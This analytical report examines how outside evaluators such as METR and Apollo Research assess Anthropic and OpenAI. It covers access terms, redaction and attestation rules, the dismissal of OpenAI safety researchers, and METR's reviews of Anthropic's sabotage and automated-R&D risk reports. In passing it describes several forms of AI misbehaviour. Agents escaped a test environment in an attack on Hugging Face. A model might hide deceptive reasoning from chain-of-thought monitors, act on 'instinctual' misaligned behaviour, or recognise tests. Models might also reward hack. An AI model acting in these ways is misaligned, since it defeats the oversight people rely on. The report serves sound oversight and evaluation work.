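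But the run may fall outside the agreed period, or OpenAI may have withheld the records to protect its training methods. Apollo then has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish the fact and say that OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to leave the deleted logs out of the report. It can write that it requested an attestation, that OpenAI declined, and that it therefore can't say with confidence whether training rewarded subversion. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trivial detail or the most important finding of the four months.

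There is a fair case for some rule like this. Engineers misremember things, speculate, and talk about systems they only half know, and a published report could turn a passing remark into an established fact about the company. A formal confirmation is also better evidence than an anonymous comment. The right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since readers will tend to suspect the worst. That pressure works only if refusals are rare, because readers will learn very little from a refusal if OpenAI regularly declines on grounds of confidentiality.

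The rule's main weakness is that the company under assessment decides whether to confirm the facts that count against it. Its lawyers may advise against confirming anything damaging. California sued OpenAI in the week the agreements became public, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and a formal attestation could help the plaintiff in such a case. Requesting confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and because the list of authorised employees is limited, managers might easily guess who said it. An engineer who foresees this may decide not to mention the error log.

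Anthropic's published terms restrict what METR can publish based on the category of information, not on how METR learned it. If an Anthropic engineer told METR about a finding in conversation, METR could decide for itself whether to publish it, unless it fell into one of the redaction categories. METR would still want to check that the engineer was right.

### The seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September, before either company announced terms. They set out seven questions that anyone arranging an embedded assessment has to settle, with a range of options for each. The options for disclosure, for example, are publishing nothing, stating only that a review took place, publishing a summary, or publishing a detailed report. The table compares their recommendations with what the two companies agreed to.

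| Question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (first phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what can evaluators examine? | At least agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set question for each assessor, mostly on alignment and monitoring |
| Information: how do they gather it? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work; a stated reason for any refusal | Close to parity with risk assessment teams, with three excluded categories | Selected models, data and records; Apollo speaks only to authorised staff |
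| Duration: how long do they stay? | Continuously | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; later phases planned |
| Timing: when do assessments happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | METR is already in place if an incident occurs | Agreed periods; a follow-up by Transluce in 2027 |
| Terms: what do the parties agree beforehand? | Access rights, security rules, evaluators' independence and legal protections | Binding agreements; the team works apart from other METR staff | Signed agreements; OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on listed grounds |
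| Disclosure: what becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | METR's own assessments, with no veto and with redactions it may dispute | Two reports from Apollo, with redactions and the attestation rule |
| Escalation: who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | Formal route unclear; METR can publish its concerns | Formal route unclear |

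Anthropic's terms come closer to the recommendations on nearly every row. The smallest difference is in disclosure. Two reports from a four-month stay would be at least as frequent as Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo keeps control of its conclusions but may lose the evidence that would let others check them.

Together, OpenAI's assessors cover alignment and monitoring, but none of the announced questions is mainly about security controls and permissions, meaning what the company's agents can access and whether they can get around the restrictions. This gap is surprising because the summer pilot had found a possible weakness of this type, and the attack on Hugging Face began with agents escaping their test environment. The second METR assessment, whose scope was still open in November, might fill the gap.

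Less is known about escalation than about any other part of either arrangement. If METR found a serious flaw in a model that Anthropic planned to release the following week, it could publish, but writing a report and settling the redactions takes time. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally accountable for responding, and a route from that employee to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They also want the developer to publish a plan that says which recommendations it will adopt, and to report on its progress. If all this fails, they would eventually have evaluators go to a government body. Without such a route, an evaluator who finds an urgent problem has to rely on the goodwill of whoever they tell.

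### Does OpenAI's programme meet its pledge?

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, considered the assessors' access very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups really seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She found it odd to call someone an "employee" if they could discuss the company's affairs only with pre-approved colleagues.

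Her objection is partly about tacit knowledge. Employees help an evaluator find blind spots, because they know which tests they distrust and which problems keep coming back. An evaluator with access to Slack would see some of this as it happened. An evaluator who can talk only to people the company has selected may get honest answers but never meet the person with the most relevant doubts.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and they can use what they hear informally through the attestation process. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

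The access seems deep, but on any ordinary reading these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Apollo agrees, saying that a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, including all the relevant data, logs and documentation. It calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but by November it had both Charnock and colleagues' recommendations and Anthropic's published terms to draw on, and it chose narrower terms than either.

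Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, but he reads the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and its partners are credible. Both his concern and his approval seem fair. The later phases will show whether the limits were a cautious start or the most that OpenAI was willing to accept.

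### Are six people enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to host a team of six from their main partner. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes several practitioners on Anthropic's announcement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the internal reviews, training records and incident reports that come with employee-level access. He added that large banks get whole teams of examiners and draw on decades of practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Neither man was involved in the arrangement, and people who sell security testing may be inclined to think that companies need more of it.

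Krell is probably right about coverage. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had more text than they could read, even though they had only one incident to explain. If all six people in Apollo's placement work full time for four months, they will put in more than 25 times as many days as those evaluators spent on site that summer. But they have four broad claims to assess, and METR's team at Anthropic has to assess an entire company.

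Whether six is too few also depends on what they are supposed to deliver. A small team can find serious problems, as Rein did, without giving much assurance that no others exist.

A larger team would also be hard to staff. Going by Brundage and colleagues' staff estimates from January, which may be out of date, Anthropic is using between an eighth and more than a quarter of METR's staff, and OpenAI is using at least 30 per cent of Apollo's. Krell proposes that Anthropic embed more evaluators as its models become more capable, which would first require training many more evaluators.

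### The value of being invited back

Even with good publication terms, evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for future access, as a critic of the Hugging Face investigation had complained. In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the rules that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written to protect its members' independence. He argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the rules can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. In his deliberately silly example, an evaluator worries that he will lose both a job offer from the developer and his next invitation unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman says the Forum's check on employment would miss the pending offer.

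Both companies' terms give evaluators an incentive to soften their findings, because the company being evaluated controls their future access. Anthropic will decide whether SecureBio moves up from the first tier after seeing its review. OpenAI will decide after the first phase whether to grant Apollo the broader rights it wants in the next one. METR is already in Anthropic's top tier, so it has less to gain there but more access to lose. The right to dispute redactions in public helps when a developer interferes openly, but it doesn't prevent an evaluator from softening a sentence before anyone asks.

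This incentive would be weaker if evaluators had a fixed term that the developer could not cut short, or if someone other than the developer chose them. Neither company has announced either measure. Reuters reports that experts see letting the companies choose their evaluators as itself a threat to independence.

### First results

By early December 2026, neither placement had run long enough to test these terms properly. Apollo had not announced a start date. Even if its team began on the day the placement was announced, its four months would not end until mid-March 2027.

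On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's placement, METR published a review of part of the company's August risk report. The review belongs to a series that METR started a year earlier with less access, so it is poor evidence of what the new terms allow. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how far Anthropic is using AI to speed up the development of its models, which alarmed some people in the field. It is unclear whether that report came out of METR's placement. If it did, Anthropic let outsiders publish something quite uncomfortable within about a month of giving up its veto.

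## What do outsiders learn from developers' current and former staff?

The placements at Anthropic and OpenAI all put outsiders inside a developer. None sent a developer's employee to work at METR, Apollo Research or a government institute while still on the developer's payroll. Such a secondment would be awkward if the host assesses the employee's company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and an employee on loan would probably do both. The host could have the employee work on another company's models instead, but that company would hardly welcome a competitor's engineer.

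Developers' staff can still carry knowledge outwards by changing jobs, or by talking to evaluators while they keep the jobs they have.

### Hiring from developers

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an outside organisation hiring developers' former staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute's account of its staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The technical staff under them include people from industry, universities and nonprofits.

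The British government announced the institute in November 2023. It now tests leading models before and after release, publishes much of its testing software, and studies how to oversee AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

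The institute presents all this as collective work, so it's hard to say how much of it came from what its leaders learned at their previous employers. Their experience probably matters most where companies share the least information. The Star states that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Someone who has worked at a developer knows roughly what those details look like, which questions to ask, and when an answer sounds incomplete. They can use that tacit knowledge in a new job without revealing any particular secret.

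Former insiders' knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who left a developer three years ago has never worked on anything like the reinforcement learning run that METR is now examining at OpenAI. An institute that relies on former insiders therefore has to keep hiring new ones, and it can't compete on pay. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to go back.

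Former staff also influence what outsiders ask for. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he resigned in October 2024, according to The Next Web (2026). About fifteen months later, he was lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out what auditors need to see at each level of assurance. He presumably knew better than most outsiders which records a developer keeps.

### Fellowships and joint work

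A fellowship lets an outside researcher see a developer's work without having to judge the company. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship, which, according to The Next Web, invites external researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the lab. Like the evaluators, fellows come from outside, and they can take what they learn with them when they leave. How much they can share will depend on what they are allowed to see and what they have to keep confidential.

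Staff at developers and external organisations also work on joint projects, which can start with one interested employee. METR notes that an Anthropic staff member initiated the three-week exercise in which David Rein attacked the company's monitoring. The exercise began separately from METR's wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had its own agreements. For that assessment, staff at all four companies spent considerable time working out a process with METR because no template existed.

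UK AISI has a similar working relationship with the companies whose safeguards it attacks, though it is closer to an exchange of findings than to a shared laboratory. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The institute learns from those replies how a developer responds to a particular attack, which it could not learn from the model alone.

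### Interviews and questionnaires

Evaluators can learn from developers' staff without hiring them. During METR's assessment in early 2026, the four developers answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitored it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the answers included information missing from the companies' public documents.

Sending every company the same questionnaire makes the answers easier to compare, while an interview lets the evaluator ask follow-up questions. One Anthropic employee told METR that the company's main defence against reward hacking was to strengthen its training environments. (Reward hacking means that a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading.) An evaluator who hears this knows to examine the environments next, because if they are the main defence, a badly built one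 could undo much of the company's other work.

Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to stay reliable over the next three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not. A company may have no document that answers these questions, and its researchers may disagree about them, which an evaluator would want to know.

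On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported. Privacy matters because an engineer is unlikely to say that a manager ignored a warning while that manager is in the room. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers because of personal worries, pressure within the organisation or fear of legal trouble. They also expect staff to tell evaluators informally about concerns never raised with management.

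Developers dislike private interviews because, with no manager or lawyer present, nobody can stop an employee from straying into trade secrets or matters outside the agreed scope. Privacy doesn't fully protect the employee, because the evaluator's next request for logs or an attestation may reveal them as the source. Staff who worry about being overheard may also move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see, so an evaluator's presence could make a company harder to observe.

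### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, so some of what those evaluators learned on site presumably came through him.

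OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI then told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the employees' public letter described, and denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

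The employees dispute this, and their accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
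- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denies that he ever shared any.
- Wang says the reason given to her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive.

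Wang's case, as she describes it, therefore has little to do with evaluators. The other two cases directly concern whether a developer's staff can safely talk to evaluators.

In the letter, the three said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI said they had handled information outside its established procedures. These claims could all be true, because an executive might have approved regular contact with METR without approving a particular disclosure, and people who talk to evaluators every day could easily lose track of what had been approved.

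The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns. METR, which should know what it received from them, declined to comment to NPR. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's record justifies scepticism, but he accepts that the company's description could fit anything from a pretext to an offence that left it no choice, and that it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. The employees' accounts are more specific than the company's, which counts somewhat in their favour, but the employees have an obvious interest in the outcome.

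Staff still at OpenAI have reason to be careful either way, since they don't know which conversations were the problem. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its promise to host evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

On the second request, OpenAI has at least signed the contracts. Korbak and Balesni had feared that it would pull back from METR in particular, but METR was among the organisations that signed. On the first, Apollo's terms clearly separate authorised employees from everyone else, so authorised employees have less to guess about. Anyone else who is worried about a training run can't raise it privately with Apollo, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI. Staff need much less courage under Anthropic's policy, which encourages them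 to talk to METR as they would to a colleague.

### Future employers and cooling-off periods

People who move between developers and evaluators may take valuable know-how to a competitor, and they may evaluate a company too leniently if they hope to work there.

According to METR (2026), its evaluation platform lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. This limits the information any one employee could pass on, but researchers can still remember useful ideas from the transcripts they see. Developers already face the same risk from their own staff, who may be able to leave directly for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk in some respects.

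The difference in pay could plausibly tempt external researchers to go easy on a future employer. A UK AISI researcher near the top of the ordinary pay scale might multiply their income by joining a company whose models they test. The pay gap doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding to get a job, but it would be hard to detect if someone had.

There is better evidence that evaluators soften their work to keep a good relationship with a company. In its report on the early 2026 assessment, METR admits that its need for good relations with developers affected its judgement. It let companies withdraw silently and contested relatively few redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR made these choices itself, and the companies had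 no right to approve the report. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim can simply be good editing.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take certain jobs. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of US law, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid employment or consulting work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff must wait one year before taking senior financial roles at a client. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should similarly wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors.

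The two American rules support only the first half of this proposal. They reduce an examiner's incentive to please the institution under examination by restricting moves to it, but as the paper describes them, they would not stop the examiner from joining a competing bank the next day. Protecting trade secrets would require a broader ban, which could keep an evaluator from working at nearly every frontier developer because there are so few. A year might be long enough for much of the evaluator's knowledge to go out of date, but their skills would be getting out of date too.

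Charnock and colleagues recognise that waiting periods could make evaluators, who are already scarce, harder to recruit. Rotating evaluators between reviews would weaken their ties to any one company, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore emphasise disclosure in particular. Accounting firms must describe in writing, before they accept an audit and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. Evaluators could do the same with little effort.

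Disclosure also covers people who move from industry into an institute, unlike a rule about which jobs staff can take next. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and was heading for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion by the time the New York Times interviewed him. The sale removed his financial interest in a company that the institute tests. Former employees can also sell their shares, but they will still know the people whose work they are judging.

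## How do outsiders review a developer's own account of its risks?

Evaluators' independence matters most when they judge a developer's own claims. The employees who write a risk report know the models well, but their employer wants to use those models. A paired review lets outsiders question these employees, ask for evidence that the public won't see, and write their own verdict.

METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of how outside review works. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules about which safeguards more capable models need. Two Anthropic staff members also reviewed the report.

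Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little of this risk and gave three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

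### From first draft to publication

An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, marked with its planned redactions and replacement text. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel but not, at first, with the rest of METR. Anthropic soon shared a draft of its internal review and allowed the team to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. The team also received sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests.

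METR then sent Anthropic what it calls an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training hadn't directly penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Such a penalty might teach the model to leave out its deceptive reasoning while still deceiving people.

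METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. This is a small example of the transfer between developers that Brundage and colleagues hope for, although METR reused its own questions rather than passing on a developer's safeguard.

A company can fill in a checklist wrongly, on purpose or because the person answering doesn't know. To guard against this, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic openly asked on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed only one of these interviews by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is a weak check on ten assumptions, though a company that expects interviews has some reason to answer carefully.

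METR also asked for more detail on five topics. The most productive request was about training pressure on the chain of thought, meaning anything in training that rewards or penalises what a model writes while reasoning. Anthropic's safety argument depended on how much of this pressure there was, and Anthropic had first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

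Other answers were harder to check. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute is the amount of computation it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR couldn't directly verify the figures. On whistleblowing, METR had Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a breach of its policy related to sabotage.

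After gathering this evidence, METR judged 16 of the report's claims one at a time. It asked whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. A problem counted as critical only if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical problems. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

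Judging claims this way lets reviewers reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion, and show the developer which step needs work. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. METR says Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of the earlier issues, though some in the published version had not been in earlier drafts.

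METR also assessed the redactions in Anthropic's report. It considered what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether secrecy outweighed the public interest, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some missing evidence about the differences between models. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared.

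Finally, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information, as their non-disclosure agreement required, and made no changes. Both documents came out on 28 October, ten weeks after METR received the draft.

### Agreeing for different reasons

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low, but it was less convinced that Anthropic would have noticed a model with bad intentions. Anthropic relied on the argument that any deceptive motive in Opus 4 would show in its behaviour or written reasoning, because the model couldn't plan a long deception without writing anything down.

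METR replied that a model might not need to plan. Training could make some misaligned behaviour "instinctual", so that the model did it without any reasoning a monitor could read. The model might also learn to recognise a test without ever writing that it was being tested, and its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would then be weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. METR's questions had revealed a training pressure that made this more plausible.

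METR still thought the danger was small, partly from experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting Opus 4, but they weaken as models become more capable. A developer that reads only METR's conclusion would miss this. METR's recommendations were mostly meant to prepare for that problem: better records of incidents, harder tests of long tasks, and tests of whether monitors catch known bad behaviour and whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use.

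### Reviews of a report that keeps changing

By March 2026 Anthropic had written a sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted report and other material, and wrote two reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and the other review covers a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In both, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinions.

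If a developer fixes its mistakes and the reviewer then publishes only a review of the corrected report, readers will think the developer made no mistakes and the reviewer found nothing. Publishing reviews of both the original and the corrected report, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews, gives readers more work but lets them see what the reviewing achieved.

METR did the same in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over the research in some field. METR (2026) advised readers to start with its original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. That review was much harsher than the earlier ones.

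Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the research itself.

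METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report on the evidence in that report alone. It agreed because, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. If METR had said only whether it thought the risk was low, readers wouldn't have learned that it found Anthropic's case for that conclusion insufficient.

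The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the corrections that Anthropic planned to make. METR also recommended more detailed surveys with larger samples and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### One report, two very different reviews

In August 2026 Anthropic issued its next company-wide account, a *Risk Report* (2026) with separate chapters on misalignment, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two on quite different terms. The table compares these reviews with the earlier ones.

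| Published | Subject | METR's access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, calls and one structured interview | Anthropic checked the review for secrets and changed nothing |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | A review of each version of the report |
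| 8 May 2026 | Automated R&D (February report) | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | An original and an updated review |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment (August report) | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated R&D (August report) | Private report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |

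Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced METR's placement, so they had none of the access that came with it, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's comments led to small wording changes, some clarifications and an improvement in METR's methodology, but the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

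Reviewers who have only the report can tell whether its argument is coherent, but they will struggle to check whether its facts are true. In the pilot, METR learned about the training pressure only because it could question Anthropic's first answer, and nothing in the draft would have revealed the mistake. The limited access is also awkward because of the chapter's subject. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low.

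Anthropic didn't use its veto, so the veto did no visible harm here. But readers see only the reviews a developer lets through, so if Anthropic had blocked a critical one, they probably wouldn't have known it existed.

The November review came out of a much larger project. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) quotes METR's summary of its evidence. METR had scores for unreleased models, records of gains in training efficiency, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents about research AI agents had done on their own. METR's interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic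 researchers, who METR believes are the best informed on the subject at the company, met its team frequently, collected data and commented on its analysis.

METR used this evidence to check Anthropic's claim in August that it had not reached the early-warning threshold in its policy. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

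In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but cautiously disagreed about the threshold, judging it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

Anthropic and METR were closer on the numbers than this suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly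 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's argument is stronger. Nobody can measure research speed to within a few per cent, so an estimate just under two is almost no evidence that the true figure is under two. An early-warning threshold is also supposed to prompt action before anyone is sure. Anthropic could fairly reply that its best guess was below the threshold and that it said so. But it included its doubt in the private version for METR and left it out of the public one, and the public might never have learned of the difference if no outsider had read the private version.

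### Most of the evidence, redacted

Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. It judged that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. This was apparently the report that alarmed people in the field in November.

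Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that the assessment had begun well before METR's placement inside the company and was separate from it. The assessment therefore isn't evidence of how Anthropic's new terms work. Anthropic also had a much broader right to redact it than those terms allow, and used that right heavily.

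METR had submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could say that evidence had been removed and that its findings depended on it, but couldn't restore it. 80,000 Hours reports that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. That is a fair point, because an exact account of how a company doubled its speed would be valuable to any competitor, but the same argument would justify hiding the evidence in nearly any assessment of this subject. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the material. Lawmakers,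 or a government institute, could then check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals.

Readers who can't see the evidence can still ask whether METR had a reason to exaggerate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and that its team disagreed to some extent about the findings. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and faster progress may well attract investors even though it alarms people who worry about safety. The fact that Anthropic allowed this conclusion to become public is therefore not strong evidence that it would allow one that was only embarrassing.

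The two reviews of the August report also show that a reviewer's formal rights don't reliably predict how much the public gets to see. Jurkovic and colleagues published everything they wrote, even though their work was subject to a veto. The other team had far better access but had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published review, largely because that access had given it material there was reason to withhold.

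### The same questions for four developers

In the November project, METR gathered its own evidence as well as judging Anthropic's. It had already tried this across the industry. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of frontier AI. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, was the pilot for these assessments.

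The process resembled a paired review, except that there was no developer's draft. METR made the same requests to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company answered a questionnaire, shared information about the pace of progress, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

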